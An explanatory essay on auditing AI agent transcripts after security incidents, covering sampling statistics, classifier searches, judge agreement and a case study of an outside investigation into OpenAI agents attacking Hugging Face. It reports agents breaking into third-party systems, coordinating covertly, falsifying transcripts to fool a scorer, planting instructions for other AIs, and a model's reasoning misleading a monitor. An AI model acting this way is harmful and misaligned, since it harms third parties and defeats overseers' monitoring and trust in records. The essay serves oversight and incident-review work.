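If a share p of the records is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen records are all clean is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Reviewers who find nothing bad can work out how large p could be before the chance of that result fell below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,000 randomly chosen records are all clean, reviewers can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of the whole set is bad. In a set of 141,006 runs, that still allows up to about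 420 bad ones.

The rule assumes that the sample is random and that readers recognise every bad record in it. If they notice only 80% of bad records, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), or 0.375% for a sample of 1,000. The rule gives no usable limit if the developer picked the sample.

### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic began re-examining its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. By the next day it had identified all three incidents described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. In four of those six runs, Claude attacked the same company.

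A random sample of 1,000 would probably have missed all six. Each had a 1,000 in 141,006 chance of being picked, so the chance of picking at least one was 1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶, or about 4%.

| Size of random sample | Chance of including any of the six runs | Bad runs that a clean sample still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | About 420 |
| 10,000 | 36% | About 40 |
| 55,400 | 95% | About 6 |

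Even the largest sample in the table would be quite likely to miss a particular run. To have a 95% chance of including the Mythos 5 transcript, reviewers would have to read 95% of the set, or about 134,000 transcripts.

The underlying fault was a misconfiguration that left test environments connected to the internet. It probably affected many runs of the same test, including those in which Claude did nothing wrong, so sampling a few transcripts from every environment could have exposed it with less reading than sampling 1,000 from the full set. But this works only for faults that runs share, and reviewers have to suspect that kind of fault before they choose the sample.

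Anthropic instead used what it calls an agentic search, in which an AI system chooses where to look. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. It disclosed this in September. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. That brought the total to seven runs and moved the earliest break-in from April to January.

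The mistake came at the first step, defining the set of transcripts to review. Even good rules and good readers couldn't find a break-in in transcripts that had been left out. The episode also suggests that outside review can help before the reviewers read anything, because the company has to put its records in order.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Reading those at five minutes each would take one person roughly 400 years of full-time work, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

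Anthropic already knew about all four incidents, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the impression that the scan uncovered them. They served more as a test of the scan, and a weak one, because a search that finds only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones, since earlier and smaller scans had found them. Anthropic's summary doesn't mention a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan passed over. The result is good evidence against a large group of similar break-ins, but much weaker evidence against a fifth.

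### A two-stage search, worked through

Suppose a set of 100,000 transcripts contains 100 bad ones. Reviewers run a classifier, a program that sorts records into categories. It flags 90% of the bad transcripts (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

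The classifier has cut 100,000 transcripts to 1,089, which a small team can read. Only 90 of those are actually bad, so its precision is about 8%. Even a good classifier can have precision this low when bad transcripts are rare. Here harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones by 999 to one, so even a 1% error rate produces far more false alarms than real finds. If the set had contained only ten bad transcripts, the classifier would still have flagged about 1,009, of which nine were bad. Publishing the number of flags as if they were findings would greatly exaggerate the problem, so people have to read the flagged transcripts before anyone draws a conclusion from them.

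The reviewers don't know that ten cases remain among the unflagged transcripts. If they read 1,000 of these at random, they have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 300 missed cases, at 95% confidence. Since the search found 90 cases, it may have found less than a quarter of the total. To rule out ten or more misses at the same level of confidence, the reviewers would need to read about 25,600 unflagged transcripts at random and find no cases.

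Reviewers can also narrow the range with less work. If the classifier scores each transcript, they can take most of their sample from just below the cut-off, where misses are most likely. They can also plant known cases among the records and count how many the search finds.

Another option is to run a second search that works differently and look at the overlap. If the first search finds 90 cases, the second finds 80, and 72 appear in both, the first search found 72 of the second's 80, or 90%. That suggests a total of about 100. The estimate assumes the two searches miss cases independently. In practice both tend to miss the subtle ones, so the true total is probably higher.

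### Tools for searching transcripts

Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using words such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This search found a few but missed many, because models refuse in many ways. The researchers then gave an AI system their four definitions and had it classify whole transcripts.

They did this with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that organises transcripts into a database, runs keyword searches or AI classifiers over them, and compares the results with human labels. It also makes the AI system explain each label it assigns and cite the messages that support it. Transluce's Docent similarly uses AI to summarise, group and search transcripts. Dubois and colleagues credit Docent's makers with discovering that error messages in AgentHarm, a set of tests of whether agents comply with harmful requests, had revealed a file path from which the model could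 infer that it was being evaluated.

The citations are useful because AI classifiers sometimes report things that plainly aren't in the transcript. Some start doing the agent's task instead of grading it. They also tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts, so Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting long transcripts.

A more worrying fault is that the model under review can influence the classifier through what it writes. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50% of them.

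Reviewers should not always hide the chain of thought. The same monitor would have caught another of the incidents, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. The safest approach is to search both with and without the reasoning and have people read the transcripts where the answers differ. There may be few of these. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a study of how models behave when told to make a profit, scored 3,600 trials both ways, and 94% of the labels stayed the same. But the exceptions could include the most important cases, as the Mythos 5 transcript shows.

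Dividing a transcript may also make reviewers less likely to accept a misleading story that runs through it. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from a run separately, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised that the systems were real for only about 1% of its actions. But some misbehaviour only becomes visible over many steps, so reviewers also need to search the whole run.

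### When two readers disagree

Two careful people can read the same flagged transcript and label it differently. Reviewers can measure how often this happens by having both people label a shared batch without seeing each other's answers. In this invented example, two readers look for rule-breaking in 100 transcripts.

| | Reader B: broke a rule | Reader B: did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: broke a rule | 20 | 10 | 30 |
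| Reader A: did not | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 85 transcripts, but they would have agreed on many even if they had labelled at random. Reader A chooses "broke a rule" 30% of the time and reader B 25%, so by chance both would choose it on 7.5% of transcripts (0.30 × 0.25) and both would choose "did not" on 52.5% (0.70 × 0.75). The agreement expected by chance is therefore 60%.

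Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the readers achieved. The formula is κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), which here gives (0.85 − 0.60) / 0.40, or about 0.63. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On one widely used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement.

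Kappa can be low even when readers agree on most transcripts, if the thing they are looking for is rare. Suppose two readers each flag two transcripts out of 100, but not the same two. They agree on 96%, yet chance would produce 96.08%, so kappa is −0.02. Kappa is closer to the truth than the percentage for anyone who cares about the violations, since the readers didn't agree on a single one. But it is also unstable, because one shared flag would raise it to 0.49 and two would raise it to 1. Publishing all four numbers in the table (flagged by both readers, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither) avoids the problem.

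*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with people on whether coding agents had overstepped their limits. One judge, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, scored a kappa of 0.85 on a measure of which files the agents read, but about zero on two other measures. The paper attributes the low values partly to the rarity of violations. Rarity can explain a low kappa, but it doesn't show that the judge could find the rare violations. Most of the disagreements also involved exceptionally long logs, which suggests that the judge had lost track of what the agent had used so far.

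### AI judges compared with people

Whether AI systems can take over most of the reading depends partly on how well people do it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six annotators check 30 chatbot responses each for specific violations. For *Lies We Can See* (2026), people and an AI judge labelled 48 logs of agents that could deceive others by word or action, choosing from 23 labels at each step. *The Profit Alignment Problem* used two annotators, one an expert in safety and compliance, on a sample of 100 trials.

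| Study | Kappa between two people | Kappa between a person and the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *Lies We Can See* | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| *The Profit Alignment Problem* | 0.68 | 0.71 and 0.81 |

On these tasks, the AI judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. That is a strong result, but the tasks were easier than most incident reviews. *EUDAIMONIA* used single responses, which are far shorter than an agent's transcript. The sample for *The Profit Alignment Problem* balanced the experimental conditions, whereas reviewers of real logs may be looking for one case in 20,000.

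Comparisons with experts give broadly similar results. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labelled transcripts of AI agents working together, without knowing which model had produced them or what the AI judge had decided. The judge's kappa with the experts' majority vote was between 0.67 and 0.73 on three kinds of failure and 0.51 on a fourth. The experts agreed with each other least when trying to find every invented value in a long transcript, because it was hard to define what should count.

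Two studies reported comparable agreement between people and AI. For *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), PhD students with safety expertise checked an AI judge's verdicts on tools that agents had built or reused. The kappas for the two models were 0.72 and 0.82, but each was based on only 25 cases, so one or two different verdicts would have changed it noticeably. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) had three annotators grade 117 agent transcripts on six criteria. On the development part of the set, the kappas between people and AI for three of the criteria were 0.64, 0.73 and 0.82.

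Results on hard cases are less encouraging. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and used two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, to decide whether agents had cheated. The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs (kappa 0.87). People then labelled 31 runs, chosen mostly because they were difficult. Each judge matched the human label in only 19 of the 25 cases where everyone gave a clear answer. More importantly, the two judges agreed with each other in 23 of the labelled cases, and people disagreed with both of them in five of those 23.

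These figures are weak evidence of the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs, since the sample was deliberately hard and the people may sometimes have been wrong. But they show that two AI judges can make the same mistake, so their agreement can't replace human checking. Dubois and colleagues also warn that AI graders can favour outputs from models similar to themselves. Using a judge from another developer would reduce that risk, but the company under review probably won't want to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. Reviewers could instead run a freely downloadable model on the company's own machines.

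AI judges are probably good enough now to do most of the sorting, provided that reviewers test them on the records in question. A kappa measured on short chatbot responses is very weak evidence of how well a judge will do on ten-hour security runs. Reviewers should also be careful with rates from a single judge. Anthropic, which relied heavily on AI graders for its September assessment and could not check all their outputs by hand, trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. A grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions, so the difference between them can still be meaningful. People should still read every transcript that could support a serious accusation, especially since the analysis agents in the August investigation of OpenAI made errors.

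### A set small enough to examine closely

Some reviews can cover every record instead of a sample. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The test involved 122 runs by seven models. At five hours per transcript, five people could read all of them in about three weeks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff reviewed the full set faster, over hours and days, by combining automated scanning with expert manual analysis.

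They found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by creating fake people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the change.

Because AISI reviewed every run, it could give rates without the rule of three. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about one in five) contained unsanctioned actions, as did one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. Unsanctioned actions were common enough that a random sample of 20 of the 122 runs would have had about an 85% chance of including at least one of these ten.

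The rates do not transfer easily to other settings. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' security filters, and some of the instructions wrongly implied that there was no permitted way to succeed. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, so the count depends heavily on how reviewers divide that activity into separate actions.

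The transcripts also posed a risk to any AI system that helped read them. One agent had planted instructions where it thought other AI systems might find and follow them. An analysis agent that obeyed such instructions could misreport the transcript or do worse, so analysis agents should not have internet access or be able to change the records.

AISI was examining its own tests and said it intended to work with METR on an independent review. An outside team could realistically repeat the entire analysis of 122 transcripts and compare its labels with AISI's, but nobody could do that with 481 million.

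### When the records are real conversations

Evaluation transcripts can contain real people's data, even though most involve invented users. During its attack on a real company, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories, which became part of the transcript. Anthropic said it would publish a lightly redacted version of the Mythos 5 transcript, but initially held back the others to protect the organisations affected.

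Almost every record of ordinary use raises a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and give agents access to their email. Ezell and colleagues include an agent's browser history among the records that are useful to investigators but potentially sensitive.

The accuracy of a search affects how much privacy people lose. In the two-stage example, reviewers read 999 harmless transcripts that the classifier had flagged and another 1,000 that it hadn't. If these were private conversations, strangers would have read nearly 2,000 of them to find 90 bad ones. Reducing the classifier's false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would spare about 900 of those conversations. The sample of unflagged records is harder to shrink, because its size determines how much the reviewers can rule out.

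It helps to remove names and other identifying details before anyone reads the transcripts, and Dubois and colleagues make this part of preparing the database. The replacements should preserve whatever the reviewers need. In the invented transcript of the sales report, a label such as "administrator password 1" would hide the password while still showing that the agent took it from one place and used it in another, which a blank would not show. Automatic redaction will also miss some identifying details. If the software catches 99% of the 50,000 names in 10,000 conversations, 500 remain.

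Reviewers can also read less of each conversation. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the five turns before and after an interesting moment can be more useful than the whole transcript, and reading only those turns would also protect users. The excerpt will sometimes mislead reviewers, for example when it leaves out permission the user gave for an action 30 turns earlier. Reviewers should then be able to open more of the conversation, and the system should record that they did so and why.

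Some of the most sensitive conversations also need the closest study. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling rare but important categories, such as mental health crises, more heavily. This is statistically sound, but it makes people in distress more likely than others to have a stranger read what they wrote. A panel could limit such transcripts to one or two readers with clinical training. It should also decide in advance what readers must do if they find that someone is in immediate danger.

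The developer will usually redact the transcripts, since private details have to be removed before outsiders see them. It could also remove something embarrassing, either deliberately or through an overcautious filter. To check for this, one panel member could compare a random sample of the redacted transcripts with the originals, on the developer's premises and without taking copies. A few hundred users would lose some privacy to that person, but the panel would learn roughly how often the redaction had removed evidence along with the names.

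## A worked case: six days inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

After the Hugging Face break-in, three outsiders ran into most of these problems within a month. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, joined them on contract. Between 29 July and 16 August 2026 they spent six days at OpenAI, interviewed nine researchers there in some depth and used about $400,000 of free credits. Their 91-page report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. It describes the investigators' mistakes in almost as much detail as the agents' behaviour.

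### What the agents did

In early July OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a security test. Each agent had to break into a program through a specific flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

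The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of meeting, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden codes without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained improperly. This belief also gave them a reason to falsify their transcripts, and some did. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test.

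### Seven questions, one of them from OpenAI

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents of this kind. The next day, it agreed with OpenAI on a much narrower list of questions.

| Question | Short answer in the report |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) |
| What instructions did they have? | To use only the intended flaw; later, also requests from other agents |
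| What happened, and in what order? | The main message board opened on 8 July, the attack took off on 11 July, and most agents stopped on 12 July |
| How did the agents reason? | They often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and joined anyway |
| Did they hide their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people |
| Did they work together? | Yes, in projects that involved dozens or hundreds of agents |
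| Did ExploitGym contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat |

OpenAI asked for the last question. The question is fair, and the company's own report supports the answer. According to Forlini, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. But it is the only one of the seven questions that could shift blame from the model to the test, and the agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. Someone who read only the seven answers might conclude that a better test would solve the problem.

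OpenAI also set the period to be studied, 26 June to 13 July. It chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the software store that day, and the end date because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These are sensible limits for studying that attack, but OpenAI has disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

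In practice the investigators covered only one week of the period, because they had almost no evidence from before 6 July. That day OpenAI replaced the software store with a clean copy, which it says erased the earlier messages. The investigators saw one transcript from before then, and OpenAI assured them that no critical steps were missing.

The agreement also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. Forlini reports that OpenAI's 37-page account makes clear that its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and that the company did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later. The investigators did not see that account before publication and had no mandate to check it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's explanation of why nobody stopped the agents.

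### From two days to six

OpenAI and METR planned a single two-day visit. It grew because the investigators kept finding that they didn't have enough of the records.

| Visit | Records available | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries; later about 285 transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | The outline of the attack, but not how complete the data was |
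| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts, now with approximate times for each action | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Agents had falsified some records, and one agent had coordinated hundreds of others |

The 1.2 million board entries made up only a little over 70,000 messages and files, because agents had to cut files into hundreds or thousands of fragments to post them. The entries were selected from about 20 million in that part of the store, and an OpenAI researcher helped the investigators confirm that the rest did not look like deliberate messages.

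OpenAI had assembled the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. Such a search finds agents carrying out the intrusion but can easily miss those that planned or supplied the work. On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data, but said they could go ahead without it if they clearly described the gap. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying that reconstructing the full data would take substantial extra time.

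OpenAI changed how it selected transcripts after tests showed how large the gap was. For the third visit, it supplied every ExploitGym run by the two models between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board's address. This came to 1,196 transcripts, some of which it had supplied before. The new rule is better partly because it is simple enough for anyone to see what it would miss, which is much harder with a list of suspicious keywords.

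The larger set changed the investigators' understanding of what had happened. They had often seen the word "PHASEONE" and thought it meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the team did not know about this agent or the falsified records until that visit, and understood much of this only on the final day.

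A report based on the first visit could have stated its limits accurately and still missed the most important finding about concealment. The investigators were still making major discoveries on the sixth day, so a seventh might well have produced more.

### Testing whether the records were complete

The message board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, so the investigators could check one against the other. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for where an agent wrote each one. If a message's author did not appear in the transcripts, the transcripts were incomplete.

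In the first test, on the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and the search traced only three to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages. About 300 were clearly about the attack, and OpenAI could trace 25% of those.

Fifteen messages is a tiny sample, but it was enough to detect a gap this big. Even if we accept OpenAI's count of six, the 95% confidence interval for the share of relevant messages from agents whose transcripts the investigators had is about 16% to 68%. So at least a third of the relevant messages probably came from agents whose transcripts they didn't have.

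The test on the third visit went much better. The analysis agent found the exact action that produced 93 of the 100 messages. For another six it found the author but not the action, often because part of the transcript was missing. That leaves one message without an author. (The report's table of these results adds up to 101, so it seems to count one message twice.)

If 99 of 100 random messages came from agents in the set, we can be 95% confident that at least about 95% of all the messages did. METR puts the share at "well over 95%", which is likely but slightly more than the sample alone can establish. For exact actions, 93 out of 100 gives an interval of about 86% to 97%, and METR estimates a little over 90%. Using a separate method, METR found that restarts of the agents' machines had wiped around 3–4% of their activity.

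These figures describe messages rather than agents, so an agent that read the board, joined the attack and wrote almost nothing would hardly affect the result. The test also doesn't cover messages sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the software store, but the investigators did not check that estimate carefully. Some agents also exchanged files on outside services. Even a 1% gap would be more than 600 messages, so the test can't rule out that something rare but important is missing.

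### Records that the agents had falsified

A complete set of records can still be false. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. In the invented example of the sales report, the equivalent would be the agent changing its log to show a harmless search instead of the administrator login.

All the falsified entries the investigators found were small and obvious tests. As far as they could tell, the entries were meant to fool the automated scorer, not human readers. But they would also mislead a person who took the transcript at face value.

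The figure of 96 comes from a classifier and is too low, because the classifier missed cases that the investigators know of, including one by the agent that had started the board. An earlier search for deception hadn't picked up the practice at all. Estimates of the share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts depend even more on the method. One search found 20% or more, while earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%.

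The investigators doubt that they missed any better falsifications. They argue that tampering without leaving a trace is much harder than the crude tests they found, so they would expect to have also seen attempts of middling quality. This is reasonable, but the searches had already missed some of the crude cases, so the lack of middling attempts is only moderate evidence that there were no better ones.

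The copy of the board may also be unreliable. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the computers the board ran on, so they could have deleted or changed messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thinks this is unlikely, because it saw agents try to delete messages and fail, and because they had little reason to do so. But it had no transcripts from those last days to check.

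The transcripts also didn't record when each action took place. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent checked a clock, and tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test also drew more heavily on stretches with many clock readings. The estimates are good enough for a chart of the whole week, but risky for deciding which of two agents produced an idea first.

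### What went wrong with the analysis agents

The investigators had little choice but to use AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. A transcript of two million tokens contains roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person about 100 hours to read. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, three people reading full time would need more than 20 years. METR says a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI.

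Analysis agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did most of the reading, often by directing large groups of other agents. They wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check properly. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details, or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The investigators tried to check the most important claims by hand, and made the agents set out their evidence so that a person could follow it.

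Some errors still went unnoticed for a while. An agent preparing an early chart left out a large amount of data. Another agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them.

Charitable summaries are more worrying than mistakes like these because each detail can be correct, which makes the problem harder to recognise even when someone looks. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too bad, since the other agents on the board had approved the behaviour.

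GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They worried that reading about agents working together against the rules might encourage it to do the same. A second model from another developer would at least have missed different things.

Relying on OpenAI's model also made the team depend on the company's cooperation. OpenAI's security filters blocked some of the analysis until the company switched them off. It also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. A less cooperative developer could have slowed the work a great deal without refusing anything outright.

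These problems affect some of the report's findings more than others. To find out why agents joined the attack, analysis agents labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and 97 showed interest in the scorer while 89 showed interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The analysis agents judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to inspect the labels carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

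The general finding is still believable, because the agents already knew how to generate the codes and had much less reason to steal them. The percentages are far less reliable. The search for agents that thought of warning a human found between three and six, none of which warned anyone, but it could also have missed some.

Greenblatt expects this kind of investigation to get harder. The agents in this case reasoned in ordinary language, weren't generally much more capable than people, and left fewer records than a team of agents running a whole company would. He thinks AI's ability to pursue large, unwanted projects is growing faster than its ability to help people understand them. This is one investigator's impression after a difficult month, but he based it on the transcripts.

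### Redaction and the next invitation

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. Where it did so, OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on wording that would tell readers something was missing. A statement at the top of the report says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful, but readers have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important.

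The redactions cover how OpenAI trained and used the research model, and how often the agents' machines restarted. The chart of restarts may contain rounded numbers, and the report deliberately does not explain how the investigators might have rounded them.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked where they were unsure of the meaning. In one raw excerpt, an agent considered keeping a method to itself "to avoid swarm and service patch". The investigators thought it might have feared that people would fix the weakness, or might have meant human responses more broadly. Because the excerpt is quoted, readers can check these interpretations against the agent's words, which they couldn't do with a paraphrase.

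The investigators themselves did not have the transcripts of the raw reasoning while editing most of the report, which they did away from OpenAI's offices. During that time they added some stories that they could no longer check. In one, an agent agreed to risk its own task for an experiment that would help the other agents. The investigators think the agent went ahead, but they couldn't confirm it.

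OpenAI commented on the drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. The investigators made corrections and revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they admit they were "consciously aware" that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

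METR deserves credit for admitting this, as few reviewers would. But the footnote doesn't identify the judgement calls, so readers can't correct for them. Concern about future access could affect which facts come first or how alarming they sound, without changing the facts themselves. The drafts contained confidential material, but a list of the kinds of changes OpenAI requested, and which ones the investigators accepted, would have revealed very little of it.

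### The critics and the authors' defence

Some critics thought three investigators and seven questions were far too few for an event of this size. They also objected that the investigators couldn't study the main model or the agents' wider attack on OpenAI's own systems. Others argued that the report wasn't independent, because OpenAI could cut the text and would decide whether to invite the investigators back, and that OpenAI had therefore gained the good publicity of an outside investigation without undergoing one.

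Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the policy research nonprofit AI Now Institute, left OpenAI in 2021. She argues that intellectual property is no reason to keep outsiders out, because the makers of nuclear systems and aircraft care about their secrets too, and outsiders can still examine their products. She is right that secrecy and inspection can coexist, but inspectors in those industries often have legal powers that METR lacked.

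The investigators reply that OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and answered their questions openly. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. The best evidence for their view comes from mid-August, when OpenAI already had a draft that disclosed it covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI could have let them publish it, but instead confirmed the gap with its own larger test and then supplied the transcripts that exposed the falsified records.

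This makes a cover-up of that week hard to believe. The complaint about scope still stands, because openness about seven questions doesn't answer the ones left out. The investigators also weren't fully independent, since OpenAI decided which records they saw and had final approval over what non-public information they could publish.

### What a full investigation would need

The table compares the access the investigators got with the access METR asked for in its July proposal, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The proposal is the fairest standard because METR wrote it before it knew what OpenAI would allow.

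| The July proposal | The August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | Nearly complete for 7–13 July; one transcript from before 6 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
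| Ideally, retrain without parts of the data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |
| Judge whether the planned fixes address the cause | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigators therefore got most of the information they needed to describe the attack, but almost none that would explain its origins. They could not ask whether similar behaviour had occurred often in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had sometimes trained agents to collaborate, which might explain why they obeyed requests on the board so readily. The agreement did not allow the investigators to pursue this obvious lead.

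Publication came four weeks after the agreement with OpenAI. The work succeeded as the kind of quick, narrow investigation that METR had said could come first.

Lack of access to the model would be the hardest obstacle to a second investigation. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack and closed it to research, including by its own staff. The precaution is understandable, but it leaves even the answer about ExploitGym untested. To check whether impossible tasks caused the cheating, investigators would give the same model tasks it could solve and see whether it still cheated. If OpenAI has kept the encrypted copy, it could allow that experiment on an isolated computer.

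## Reaching a verdict and checking the reviewers

Members of a panel may interpret the same evidence differently, even with access to the model and every transcript, but they still have to publish one report. Readers who can't see the evidence need to know how the members reached a shared conclusion and whether anyone has tested the members' accuracy.

### From separate readings to one conclusion

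Suppose five reviewers must judge whether the monitoring gap behind an incident still exists. If the chair speaks first and says the developer has closed it, the others may drift towards that view. So before any discussion, each member privately writes down the probability that the gap remains and the evidence for that figure. Three write 10%, 15% and 20%, and the other two write 60% and 70%. The average is 35%, which nobody on the panel believes. When they compare notes, they find that only the two with high figures had read a settings file from the week after the repair. If the panel had started with an open discussion, those two might have assumed that the majority knew better and never mentioned the file.

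Numbers also expose disagreements that words can hide. Two members can both call a risk "unlikely" when one means 5% and the other 40%.

The reviewers' report then has to separate what they saw from what they inferred, and list what they could not check. For the invented transcript of the sales report, part of the reviewers' report might look like this.

| Statement | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
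| The agent logged in with an administrator's password from the "backup" folder | Observed in the log | Near certain, unless someone altered the log |
| The agent knew that the folder was off limits | Inferred from its written reasoning | Four members say 90%; one says 60%, because written reasoning can mislead |
| Nobody had approved the password for agents | Not checked, because the panel had no access to approval records | None given |

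The dissenting member should write the explanation in the second row, because the majority would probably explain the dissent less well. A recorded dissent also gives later investigators a place to start if the majority turns out to be wrong.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a formal version of this procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions without meeting. A facilitator collects their answers and reasons, removes the names, and sends everyone a summary. The experts can then revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the facilitator reports the middle answer and how far the other answers are from it.

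Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early trial in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their final ones from 167 to 360. The experts agreed much more closely by the end, but nobody could check whether their estimates had become more accurate. People can move towards the middle because they have learned something or because they are tired of defending an unusual answer.

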